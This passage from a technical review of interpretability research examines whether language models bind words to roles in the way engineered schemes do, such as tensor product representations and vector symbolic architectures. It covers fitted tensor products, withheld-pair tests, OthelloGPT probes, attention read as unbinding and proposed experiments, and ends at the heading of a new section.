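The last line is the code for "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", provided the other words keep their roles. In a real model, the researchers pass both versions of "clever" through W, then subtract one and add the other. They edit the model's own activation, not the imitation, so anything the imitation failed to capture stays in place.

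A complete edit has to cover many tokens. If each token stores all the words before it, the edit at "lawyer" has to make the exchange in the table, using roles specific to that token. "Doctor" came before "clever" in the original sentence, so the edit there would only add a pair.

The researchers tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS-20b, with 100 examples of each. On average, the model gave the answer that fitted the edited input 90.3% of the time. The table shows some of the types they describe in detail.

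| Edit | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Change a number, such as 3 to 8 | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
| Change which function the program calls | Python | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Python | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Tense | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Tense | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Tense | 0.958 |

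Most of these are above the overall average, so some of the other types must have been less reliable.

The researchers then repeated the edits only at the affected word's own token. Changing one word into another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different role worked much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to be mostly local to its token, while information about structure is spread over many tokens. The finding about identity agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's results from patching single countries.

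Moving an adjective also changes its position in the sentence, so the edits might have changed only linear order. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth. The grammatical change differs, because the librarian is the object in one sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the other. If only linear order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other, but each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. When the sentences had relative clauses, some edits swapped between sentences worked up to 61% of the time, so linear position probably plays a part too.

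Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used a similar fit to predict the results of activation patching. They also derived a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of learned features, from such a fit. In the patching test, the model read that an actor will see a student and had to complete a passive version of the sentence. Instead of copying activations from a prompt in which the actor is a linguist, Zhang and McCoy computed the difference between the two prompts from the tensor product:

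W [(f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject]

In three language models, the effects of the computed patches across layers and tokens correlated with those of ordinary patches at more than 0.999. This is weaker evidence for binding than it may seem, because the role is the same throughout. A model with an unrelated vector for each noun as subject would also have a fixed difference between the vectors for "linguist" and "actor".

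### Withholding some of the pairs

The fit as a whole has the same ambiguity, because DISCOVER could fit a network that has a separate vector for every pair, such as "C in third place". Suppose each letter vector has a single 1, in its own component, and zeros elsewhere, and the role vectors do too. The outer product of C and "third" is then a grid with a single 1, and W maps this grid to one of W's columns. Each pair gets a different column, and each column can be any vector, so the formula can represent a list of unrelated vectors.

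To separate the two possibilities, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of DISCOVER's training data, for instance by removing every list with C in third place. The network under study had already learned from such lists. If the network combines letters and places systematically, DISCOVER can learn the vector for C from lists with C elsewhere, learn the vector for "third" from lists with other letters in third place, and multiply the two. If the network uses an unrelated vector for "C in third place", DISCOVER can't learn that vector from the remaining lists.

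A success could still be luck, so the researchers worked out the best possible score without systematic binding. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose the training data never had A first, C third or D fourth. The imitation can still place M, Q and W correctly, and at best it also conveys that A, C and D belong somewhere in the three gaps. There are 3! = 6 ways to fill them, so guessing succeeds one time in six. For n withheld pairs, the baseline is

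1 / n!

With one withheld pair the baseline is 100%, because only one gap is left. The test therefore needs lists with at least two.

McCoy and colleagues tested the method on two networks whose codes they had designed. One encoder used tensor products, and the other used a random vector for each pair. When no pairs were withheld, DISCOVER imitated both well, which confirms that an ordinary fit cannot distinguish them. When pairs were withheld, it still worked on the tensor-product network but failed completely on the random-vector network.

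Most of the real networks passed. As more pairs were withheld, DISCOVER stayed well above the baseline for full stops in all seven language models, except in some of their first layers. It also stayed well above the baseline for five of the six GPT-OSS-20b tasks and all but one of the letter networks. In an exploratory test on short sentences, Zhang and McCoy found that their fit also extended to withheld pairs.

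The letter network that failed was the ordinary transformer trained on interleaving. Its failure doesn't clearly show that it stores unrelated vectors, because the same type of network got a perfect score when the researchers were tuning the method on two other withheld letters, B and E. Unrelated vectors would have allowed a score of at most 50% in that test.

The other failure was arithmetic, where DISCOVER scored 0.43 during tuning with two withheld numbers, below the baseline of 0.5. This is possibly because the model has already started calculating. If a token contains the product of two numbers, a sum of separate pairs can't represent it in general, because the product depends on both numbers together. The experiment didn't test this explanation. There may also have been too little data, since the researchers withheld three of the digits from each place in the problem.

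DISCOVER itself can also cause a failure. If its vectors are long enough, it can settle on the list of unrelated vectors even when the network's code is systematic. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty that pushes it to use fewer dimensions. In three language models, the penalty raised the score on withheld pairs at full stops from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90. They chose its strength using withheld pairs that were not in the final test. The penalty helps DISCOVER find a regular code but can't add regularity to the network's activations.

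For the language models, this test used a narrower range of sentences than the earlier fits. All the sentences whose activations were taken at the full stop had the form "the NOUN VERBED the NOUN, and the NOUN VERBED the NOUN". With freer sentences, a noun withheld as subject could appear in the same linear position in another grammatical role, and the fit would then include part of the withheld pair. The fixed form prevents this, but the test doesn't show how systematic the code is in ordinary text.

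A network with a systematic code may also fail on combinations it has never seen. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that networks may develop a systematic code only for the combinations in their training data, because training doesn't shape the vectors for other combinations.

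### What the tensor product leaves out

Surprisingly, at the full stops of complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the separate decoder reconstructed 96% from the imitation and 71% from the real activations, even though it was trained only on real activations.

McCoy and colleagues think the real activations contain a tensor product plus some noise, and that the decoder learned to rely on the tensor product, which the imitation supplies without the noise. They take this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 view that neural networks come close to being symbol systems but never become exact ones. The average of 0.903 for the edits also fits this view, since every edit would have worked if the symbols were exact.

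But the comparison favors the imitation, which the researchers compute from the sentence's actual words and their correct roles, so no word can be missing. The model may have lost some words by the time it reaches the full stop. The higher score is good evidence that the decoder relies on the part of the activation that the tensor product describes, but it doesn't show that the real activation still contained every word in a noisy form.

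Zhang and McCoy found that, for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", their tensor products explained more than 90% of the variance in the activations of models designed to summarise a text in one vector. In three language models, including GPT-OSS-20b, they explained more than 60% of the variance at the full stop, so almost 40% could be unexplained.

Unless the fit was too small or poorly trained, this remainder must depend on particular combinations of words, such as "actor" with "chef", which a sum of separate role-filler pairs cannot represent. It can't be random noise in the usual sense, because the sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, and a model normally computes the same activation for the same sentence.

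## Factoring linear probes into roles and fillers

DISCOVER predicts an activation from words and their roles. A linear probe instead predicts a single fact from an activation, and researchers usually train a separate probe for each fact. When hundreds of these probes succeed, their directions could be unrelated, or they could share parts, such as one vector for each role and one for each filler.

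High accuracy doesn't show whether linear probes factor into roles and fillers. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of puzzle-solving networks, three probes for rule violations pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Several probes for a maze task were 78% to 85% accurate, but their directions were unstable.

### Sixty-four pairs in one vector

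The board game Othello is a useful test because every position contains 64 pairs of a square and its colour. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million lists of moves. The model receives only the moves, not the board, and a square's colour can change many times because players turn over the discs they trap. Yet a probe can read the whole position from the model's 512-number vector at the latest move.

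How well a linear probe decodes the state of a square in OthelloGPT depends on the labels. According to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, early linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Accuracy was then above 99% from the end of layer four onwards.

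With three labels (empty, mine and theirs) for each square, separate probes have 192 directions. Lee and colleagues replaced these with a TPR probe, which treats squares as roles and colours as fillers:

B = M(h)

score(s, c) = r_s · (B f_c)

M is a learned linear map that turns the activation h into a grid B, called the binding matrix. Each square s has a learned vector r_s, and each colour c has a learned vector f_c. The probe predicts the colour with the highest score.

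As an example, let the colour vectors be (−1, 0) for empty, (1, 1) for mine and (1, −1) for theirs, and let B have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). A square with the vector (1, 0) scores −1 for empty, 2 for mine and 0 for theirs, so the disc is mine. A square with the vector (0, 1) scores −1, 0 and 2, so the disc is theirs. In the trained colour vectors, one axis similarly separated empty from occupied squares and the other separated mine from theirs.

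In the main version, the square vectors have 52 numbers and the colour vectors have two. The parameter counts are

separate probes: 192 × 512 = 98,304

TPR probe: 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained separate probes and a TPR probe of the same size on layer 5. The separate probes were 99.37% accurate, and the TPR probe was 99.20% accurate.

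The 42% reduction in parameters is an overestimate. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the prediction, so a linear probe needs just two directions per square, or 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. The TPR probe has 14% fewer parameters than that because it reduces the square vectors from 64 numbers to 52.

### When factoring is only rewriting

With 64 role dimensions, the probe can give every square its own row of B and so fit 64 unrelated pairs of directions perfectly, just as DISCOVER can fit a list of unrelated vectors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and the directions they calculated from a full-size TPR probe matched the separately trained ones almost exactly. They also built a version with separate vectors for the board's rows and columns. At its main size, with eight dimensions for each, this version can also fit 64 unrelated pairs, so its high accuracy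 doesn't show that the model represents rows and columns separately.

Because 64 square vectors in 52 dimensions can't be linearly independent, some squares' scores depend on those of other squares. In the small example, the scores of a third square with the vector (1, 1) would always equal the sum of the other two squares' scores. Here it would score −2 for empty and 2 for both mine and theirs, whatever was on it. The 52-dimensional probe has at least 12 such constraints, each usually involving many squares. Exact unbinding is also impossible, because Smolensky's guarantee requires linearly independent roles.

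But a probe can be accurate without unbinding exactly. Suppose that every square has its own unrelated direction and independently holds +1 or −1. If a linear code compresses these 64 values evenly into d numbers, the reading for each square contains d/64 of the correct value plus interference from the others. The chance of reading the wrong sign is roughly

Q(√(d / (64 − d)))

where Q(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. For d = 52 this is 1.9%, so a compressed probe could be about 98% accurate even if the squares shared nothing. For d = 32 it is 16%. The number of dimensions therefore can't fall very far in either case, because the probe still has to report 64 colours. Real games make this easier to some extent, since the colours of different squares are related.

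One of the controls supports this. Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each pair of square and colour, so there were no shared parts to find. A TPR probe trained on these sums also reached 99% accuracy. If that probe had 52 role dimensions, as their description implies, the compressed probe's accuracy is almost no evidence that OthelloGPT builds its directions from shared parts.

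They also tested whether the separate probes were simply low-rank, meaning that their directions span few dimensions. They used singular value decomposition to keep only the k most important dimensions of the separate probes' weights. Accuracy was 85% with k = 80, which takes about as many parameters as the TPR probe, and reaching 99% took k = 120. The TPR probe's directions span at most 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions, so the comparison favours the tensor product. However, the researchers trained the TPR probe to be accurate at its reduced size, but reduced the separate probes only after training. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary probe limited to 104 dimensions during training.

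Unrelated directions are also a realistic alternative. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that combined five hidden, independent processes. A tensor product of all five states would vary in 242 dimensions, but the models used about 10, with a separate set of perpendicular directions for each process. A similar code for Othello would give every square its own directions. The squares of a real game aren't independent, though, so the result may not carry over.

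### The shape of the board and the edits

The square vectors are better evidence. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were squares that touch it on the board. They then tested how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, predicted the cosine similarity of their vectors:

| What the TPR probe learned from | Variance explained (R²) |
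|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Random vectors for real game positions | 0.24 |
| Boards with random colours | 0.03 |

The second row shows that some of the board's shape comes from the game itself, presumably because nearby squares tend to have related colours. The rise from 0.24 to 0.54 suggests that OthelloGPT represents nearby squares similarly.

These similarities don't depend only on the activations, because the square or colour vectors can change without affecting any score if M changes to compensate. Cao and colleagues found that the angle between colour vectors moved from 131.3° to 104.5° across random seeds with no change in accuracy. The comparison with the controls is still useful because they went through similar training, but it would be more convincing if repeated over many seeds. Similar vectors for neighbouring squares also don't show that the model represents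 "mine" in the same way on all of them.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers edited the board in its activations. To change the colour of square s, they computed

ΔB = r_s ⊗ (f_new − f_old)

They used an approximate inverse of M to convert this change back into a change in the activation, which they added in every layer at the latest move. If OthelloGPT uses this information, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 test positions, it made almost no errors, even after edits to several squares at once.

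Adding the separate probes' directions worked just as well, so the edits show that the model uses the directions but not that the directions have shared parts. The researchers searched for suitable edit strengths separately for each position, so the result is a best case, and they compared it only with making no edit. Editing along other directions can be a stricter control. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, shifting a chess transformer's activations along a direction for pinned pieces changed its evaluation, but two controls made this result harder to interpret.

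Lee and colleagues show that OthelloGPT's linear directions can be factored into tensor products of square and colour vectors. They don't claim that the model computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and colours. A stronger test would hide the label "mine" for some squares during training and predict the missing directions from the remaining vectors, much as DISCOVER did with withheld pairs.

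### Deriving probes from a fitted tensor product

Zhang and McCoy approached the same question from the other side in August 2026. They first fitted a tensor product that predicts activations, then derived linear probes from it without training any classifiers. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the fit has vectors for 77 nouns, five verbs and three roles. It approximates the activation as h = W E + b, where E is the sum of the word-role grids. Finding the subject takes three steps:

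1. Undo the linear map: Ê = W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W.
2. Unbind the subject: f̂ = Ê u_subject.
3. Compare f̂ with every word's vector by dot product, and pick the word with the highest score.

The steps are all linear, so together they make an ordinary linear probe. The score for a word x is f_x · (Ê u_subject), which has the same form as the Othello probe's score. The researchers tuned the inverse on 128 activations whose words and roles they knew.

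The fit's R² was 0.90 to 0.94 in the three embedding models, which summarise a text in one vector. In the language models, it was 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. The derived probes were still nearly as accurate as trained ones in most cases, so the unexplained variance mattered little for identifying the words. The table includes some of the larger gaps, along with results from small recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM) that copy or reverse lists.

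| Network and what the probe predicts | Trained probe | Derived probe |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT: subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT: object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma: subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| GRU, reversing: first item | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| GRU, reversing: last item | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LSTM, reversing: first item | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| LSTM, copying: fifth item | 85.1% | 71.7% |

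The GRU results show that the derived probes can also match the failures of trained ones. The information was still present in that case, since the GRU's decoder produced the whole reversed list correctly 99.96% of the time when it received the tensor product in place of the real activation.

Zhang and McCoy suggest that probes for different roles may draw on the same word vectors, since their derived probes do. But their fit is as unconstrained as the full-size Othello probe, because its word vectors have 128 or 256 dimensions for only 82 words. The derived probes would work even if "chef" as subject and "chef" as object had unrelated vectors. The fit's success on withheld pairs is better evidence that the two are related.

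### Analogies and patches from the same fit

The same fit also predicts additive analogies, in which the difference between two activations carries over to another pair. For example,

"the doctor will see the poet" − "the doctor will help the student" + "the lawyer will help the student"

should be close to "the lawyer will see the poet". In a tensor product, everything shared by the second and third sentences cancels, leaving

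W [(f_lawyer − f_doctor) ⊗ r_subject]

Zhang and McCoy added this computed difference to the real activation for the first sentence and ranked all 29,645 possible sentences by their similarity to the result. This found the right sentence at least as often as adding the difference between real activations. One likely reason is that the difference between real activations also includes details specific to the second and third sentences, while the fit averages over many sentences.

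Both methods would also work if the vectors for "doctor as subject" and "lawyer as subject" were unrelated. The analogies are therefore evidence that the vectors for such pairs are added together, but not that each vector is built from a word and a role.

The same limit applies to the patches that Zhang and McCoy computed from a tensor product for each layer, such as the one that changes "actor" to "linguist". Their effects correlated almost perfectly with those of ordinary patches. A high correlation is easier to reach when many patches do nothing and others change the answer completely, because the computed patches then mainly need to have an effect where the ordinary ones do. But the effects were also close in size, differing by at most 0.0014 on average.

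This agreement shows that, in these sentences, replacing the subject affects the model's answer almost exactly as adding a fixed vector would at each layer and token. It doesn't show that the tensor product explains almost all of the activation, because each computed patch starts from a real activation and changes only the subject's contribution, so everything the fit misses stays in place. To test whether the fixed vector combines a word with a role, the researchers could fit the tensor product without any sentence that has "linguist" as its subject, then use it to compute the same patch.

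## Deciding whether learned binding matches an engineered scheme

A tensor product can describe a model's activations well even if the model uses a different scheme. Other engineered schemes might fit equally well, and some of the structure might come from the method of analysis.

The table compares the engineered schemes with two kinds of learned binding. In the first, items at separate tokens have tags. In the second, the single vector at a full stop holds several words and their positions.

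| Property | Learned: tags at separate tokens | Learned: words at a full stop | Engineered: tensor product | Engineered: fixed-length VSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Adds a tag to the content, at least approximately | Unknown, though a tensor product imitates it well | Multiplies every filler component by every role component | Multiplies, then compresses |
| Where the pairs are | One item per token | One vector | One grid | One vector |
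| How a query finds the partner | Attention matches order, names or pointers | Unknown, because a separately trained network did the reading | Multiplication by an unbinding vector | Multiplication by an inverse, then comparison with known vectors |
| Several pairs in one vector | Not by addition alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors with more pairs | Most common in the middle of the list | More common in longer, more varied sentences | None while the roles are linearly independent | Noise grows with every pair |

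The tags differ from the engineered schemes in almost every row. The full stops are closer, but two of their entries are unknown.

### Why added tags need separate tokens

Take n pairs, where pair k consists of an entity e_k and an attribute a_k. In Feng and Steinhardt's notation, the sum of all the tagged vectors is

S = Σ_k f_E(e_k) + Σ_k f_A(a_k) + Σ_k [b_E(k) + b_A(k)]

Suppose two attributes swap tags. S stays the same because its first sum contains only entities, its second only attributes and its third only tags. Applying a linear map W to each token before adding doesn't change this, because W(f + b) = Wf + Wb separates in the same way.

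Attention avoids this problem by weighting the tokens before it adds them. Suppose the query carries the first tag, and a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the country with that tag and 0.1 to the other. The output is mostly France if France has the first tag, and mostly Thailand if the two countries swap tags. With binding IDs, then, the tag does multiply the content, but only through attention at retrieval, and only if each country still has its own token.

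A nonlinear step before the sum would also work. Let the contents be 1 and 2 and their tags 3 and 5, and let the network square each token's total before adding:

(1 + 3)² + (2 + 5)² = 65

(1 + 5)² + (2 + 3)² = 61

The sums differ because (f + b)² contains the product 2fb. A transformer's MLPs can perform a nonlinear step like this, so a model could attach tags by addition and later pack the pairs into one vector. This is one possible explanation for how both kinds of learned binding in the table can exist in the same model.

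### How a tensor product can imitate an added tag

DISCOVER's formula, W (Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b, can also represent a code that only adds. To see how, append a 1 to both the content vector f and the tag vector t. With f = (2, 1) and t = (1, 3), the outer product of (2, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1) is

| | 1 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The top two entries of the last column are f, and the first two entries of the last row are t. A matrix W that extracts these two vectors and adds them gives (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4), which is f + t. W gives zero weight to the upper left block, the only part that contains products of content and tag.

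DISCOVER learns the vectors and W freely, so it could find this solution. If each token holds one pair, a good fit therefore doesn't prove that the model multiplies anything. This applies to the ordinary transformers that copy or reverse letters. Comparing this fit with the fit of a sum of a letter vector and a place vector would show whether the products improve it.

As the previous derivation showed, the imitation fails when one vector holds several pairs because it adds up the contents and the tags separately. The separate decoder could always tell "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain" using the full stop alone. A code that only adds words and roles would not allow this, so the full stops must combine them in some other way.

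The results from GPT-OSS-20b are less decisive on this point because the model could compare tokens. If "The", "spy" and "helped" each stored an unordered set of the words so far, the model could still recover the order from how the set grows from one token to the next.

### Why a good fit does not identify the operation

McCoy and colleagues can treat all the major VSAs as special cases of the linearly transformed tensor product because the outer product of a filler vector f and a role vector r contains every product f_i r_j. Any operation that adds up some of these products with fixed weights is a linear map applied to the outer product.

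Elementwise multiplication, which keeps only the grid's diagonal, and circular convolution, which sums its wrapped diagonals, are both maps of this kind.

Even binary spatter codes, which bind vectors of zeros and ones, fit the formula. They use exclusive-or, which returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. For bits x and y this equals

x + y − 2xy

so appending a 1 supplies the single terms, as it did for the added tag. Some VSAs also replace every component of the final sum by its sign. This step isn't linear, so the formula covers those codes only before that step.

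If a model used any of these operations, DISCOVER could find suitable vectors and a linear map W, but the operation could not be identified from the fitted values. As with the Othello probe, the vectors can change without affecting the predictions if W changes to compensate.

The ambiguity is greater when the vectors are long. The short sentences had 80 nouns that could be subject or object and 16 verbs, which makes 176 possible word-role pairs. The models' vectors had at least 1,600 components. With that many components, 176 pair vectors made by circular convolution would almost certainly be linearly independent, and so would 176 outer products. A linear map could then turn either set into the other exactly, so an analysis that allows any linear map cannot distinguish them.

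McCoy and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because their hypothesis is about what the whole family has in common, which is multiplying roles with fillers and adding the results. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the specific operation matters for predicting when a model's binding will fail, because a compressed code becomes noisy with fewer role-filler pairs than a full tensor product does.

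### Reading attention as unbinding

Another argument for resemblance is based on the transformer's design. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) treats keys as roles, values as fillers and attention as a soft form of unbinding. A query acts as a role cue, and the head returns the values whose keys resemble the query.

For a simplified kind of attention, this is an exact identity. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and, in its simplest version, weights each value by q · k_j. Its output is

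Σ_j (q · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j ⊗ k_j) q

The sum in brackets is a tensor product memory with the values as fillers and the keys as roles. Multiplying it by q unbinds with a role vector, a shortcut that is exact only if the keys are perpendicular.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, used this equivalence to derive a limit on memory. Keys with d components can include at most d perpendicular ones, so once there are more than d pairs, retrieval has to mix some of them. To reduce the interference, they changed how the memory M stores a new pair:

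M ← M + β (v − M k) ⊗ k

The network first retrieves the memory's current value for the key k, then stores only the difference between that value and the new value v. β controls how much of the old value the network replaces.

Most language models use softmax attention, which behaves differently as pairs are added. Suppose a query scores 10 with the right key and 5 with each of 19 others. Linear attention gives the right value 10 / (10 + 19 × 5), or 9.5% of the weight. Softmax attention gives it

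e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 19 e⁵) = 89%

Softmax attention can be written as a tensor product memory too, but only with infinitely long role vectors, because exp(q · k) expands into an infinite series of powers of q · k. The model keeps every key and value at its own token and never adds them into one grid. The tensor product memory is another way of writing the calculation and need not exist anywhere in the model.

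Dhayalkar also describes the residual stream as a superposition of bound pairs. This comparison is weaker, because a head writes the values it retrieves but not their keys. If the head gives equal weight to two tokens, its output is the average of their values, and swapping their keys would not change it.

Several heads together can preserve the pairs. Suppose one head always fetches the subject and another the object, and each has its own output matrix. For "cats chase dogs", they write

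W₁ f_cats + W₂ f_dogs

For "dogs chase cats", they write W₁ f_dogs + W₂ f_cats, which is generally different. This is a linearly transformed tensor product in which each role selects a matrix. A transformer could therefore produce the kind of code that DISCOVER fits without computing an outer product.

*Attention as Binding* also likens rotary position embeddings to the permutations that some VSAs use to represent order. But the rotations never enter the residual stream. As McCoy and colleagues point out, GPT-OSS-20b must therefore have learned to represent the places that they edited in its residual stream.

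The identity between linear attention and a tensor product holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't be evidence that training produced binding. Dhayalkar expects the analogy to work best when the keys are nearly perpendicular and each head attends to few tokens, and suggests three measurements:

- how well a probe can recover a filler from its role
- how quickly recovery worsens as pairs are added
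- how closely a simple VSA operation can imitate a head

The paper reports no results for any of them. It also attributes some reasoning errors, such as confusing two variables, to interference between bound pairs, but this explanation is a hypothesis without measurements to support it.

### When the probe supplies the binding

The *Hyperdimensional Probe* does include measurements. Bronzini and colleagues gave six language models unfinished analogies such as "Denmark:krone=Mexico:", where the answer is "peso". They trained a separate network, the encoder, to turn a model's activations into the code

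sign(φ_Denmark ⊙ φ_krone + φ_Mexico ⊙ φ_peso)

where each φ is a random vector of +1s and −1s. Multiplying the encoder's output by φ_Mexico should give something similar to φ_peso. The input combined the last token's activations from the second half of the model's layers into one vector.

The test prompts had a different form, such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The probe identified the missing word in 83% of cases on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-2-medium to 89% for Llama 3.1-8B. Scrambling Llama 3.1-8B's activations reduced the probe's accuracy to 8%, and unbinding with unrelated concepts reduced it to 10%. The activations therefore contain information that the probe needs.

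The encoder itself predicted 93% of the code's components correctly on average, but accuracy was already 75% for scrambled activations. This high baseline probably comes from the sign step. The sum of two random vectors of +1s and −1s is zero in half of its components, and if the software turns those zeros into −1, three quarters of the code is −1. An encoder that always predicted −1 would then score 75%, and the outputs for scrambled activations were indeed almost constant and close to −1.

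These results don't show that the language model uses a VSA. The researchers generated the φ vectors at random, without reference to any model, so there is no reason to expect Llama to compute φ_Mexico ⊙ φ_peso. The encoder, a nonlinear network with at least 55 million parameters, has to produce that product. It is large enough to recognise "Mexico" and "peso" in the activations and multiply their codes itself.

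The encoder may not even need to find "peso" in the activations. The training and test prompts used the same word pairs, so the encoder could detect "Mexico" and the topic of currencies, then output the code for a pair it had memorised. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word linked to the right one in a different topic, which Bronzini and colleagues attribute to memorised associations.

Llama 4 Scout ranked the right word first in only 8% of prompts, but the probe found it in 87%. When the word wasn't among the model's top five predictions, the probe still found the correct pair 70% of the time. Bronzini and colleagues conclude that the model often represents the answer without outputting it, partly because it tends to predict a space first. But an encoder that supplied memorised answers would produce the same result.

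Reading the layers through each model's own output matrix, which requires no trained probe, recovered the answer in 54% of cases on average. The answer is often present, but that doesn't show how the model binds it to "Mexico".

A second experiment, on questions about Wikipedia passages, doesn't help settle this because its codes only added concepts together. A preliminary version that can also change activations steers the language a model writes in, but language is a single concept, so this doesn't test binding either.

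Using a linear encoder removes some of these problems but not the main one. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, trained one on layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B. It turns a problem such as "What is 842 mod 910?" into a code made by circular convolution. The code for 842 is

hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2

and a further role marks it as the first number. A Python function reads the digits from the code and calculates the answer, and a decoder adds the result to the model's activations. Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that this solved 24.5 times as many problems as step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning.

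A linear encoder cannot multiply two things that it reads from an activation. But it doesn't have to, because each possible pair corresponds to a fixed vector. Let v_p be the vector for pair p, such as "8 in the hundreds place of the first number", and suppose that an ordinary linear probe w_p can tell whether that pair is present. Then

Σ_p v_p (w_p · h) = (Σ_p v_p ⊗ w_p) h

is a linear encoder that produces the whole code from the activation h. Two three-digit numbers need only 60 such probes, plus one for each type of problem. The encoder's success shows that those facts are linearly readable, which would also be true if the model gave every pair its own unrelated vector.

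A simple control would be to train the same encoder on codes that give each pair its own random vector. If the encoder did equally well, the VSA would not have helped with decoding. The VSA could still be a convenient format for further calculations, as it is in the arithmetic system.

### Experiments that could separate the schemes

The most direct test of addition uses two items and two tags. Let Z(France, 1) be the average activation at "France" when it belongs to the first pair. If the model only adds tags, then

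Z(France, 1) − Z(France, 2) − Z(Thailand, 1) + Z(Thailand, 2) = 0

If binding is multiplicative, the result is instead W[(f_France − f_Thailand) ⊗ (r₁ − r₂)], which is generally not zero. Averages from real activations will never cancel exactly, so researchers would need to compare the remainder with the variation between repeated samples. They could then add the remainder to an activation to test whether it affects the answer.

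To test whether one vector holds several pairs, researchers could block the question's tokens from attending to any earlier token except the full stop. The model would then have to answer from the full stop's vector, without a separately trained decoder. A correct answer about who helped whom would show that the model can retrieve bound pairs from that vector. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may never have needed to retrieve pairs this way.

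**Withheld pairs** are good evidence against a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, as DISCOVER's results have shown. But when each token holds only one pair, added tags pass the test too:

Z(C, third) = Z(C, second) + Z(Q, third) − Z(Q, second)

The test is more informative about multiplication when a vector holds several pairs. Even then, a model that binds systematically could fail it. Suppose the model used circular convolution, its letter vectors were linearly independent, and so were its role vectors. Someone who knew the operation could calculate the vector for "C in third place" from other examples, but DISCOVER's more general formula could fit all those examples and still assign any vector to the missing pair.

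Researchers could test whether DISCOVER detects circular convolution and elementwise multiplication by repeating McCoy and colleagues' check on networks hand-designed to use those operations. They could also fit each operation separately, using vectors of limited length, and compare how well each predicts the withheld pairs.

In a tensor product, one fixed unbinding map retrieves the subject, whichever noun it is. Researchers could learn this map from some nouns and test it on others. They would need more nouns than the dimensions those nouns span, because otherwise the map can fit each noun separately.

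A related test is whether a model can bind a filler to a mixture of roles. An engineered operation accepts any role vector, so it can use a weighted blend of two roles, as McCoy and colleagues note for tensor products. A model might instead have a separate learned matrix for each familiar role. Researchers could edit a noun's representation to be half subject and half object, much as Feng and Steinhardt tested invented tags. If the model's answers changed gradually as the mixture varied, that would suggest a continuous space of roles.

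**Error growth** differs between the schemes as well. Suppose a VSA binds n pairs by elementwise multiplication of random vectors of +1s and −1s with D components, and adds them without the sign step. After unbinding, the chance that a particular wrong item looks more similar than the right one is approximately

Q(√(D / (2n − 1)))

where Q(x) is the same normal probability as before. For D = 64, this gives:

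| Number of pairs | Chance that a particular wrong item wins |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 10% |

With 4,096 components, the chance is negligible even for 20 pairs, so a large model that made frequent binding errors with this scheme would have to be using only a small part of its vector. A tensor product with linearly independent roles makes no errors of this kind unless something else adds noise.

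Wrong answers can also help distinguish the schemes. In the random VSA, the noise doesn't favour any particular word, so a word that never appeared in the text is as likely to be the wrong answer as one that did. In a tensor product that unbinds with overlapping role vectors, the most likely wrong answers are the fillers whose roles are most similar to the queried role. Researchers could test for these patterns by extending the noun lists from five words to twenty, decoding the noun at each position from the full stop with a fixed linear map, and counting how often the wrong word is a neighbour of the correct noun, another noun from the list, or a noun that wasn't in the list.

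## Finding what sparse dictionary features lose

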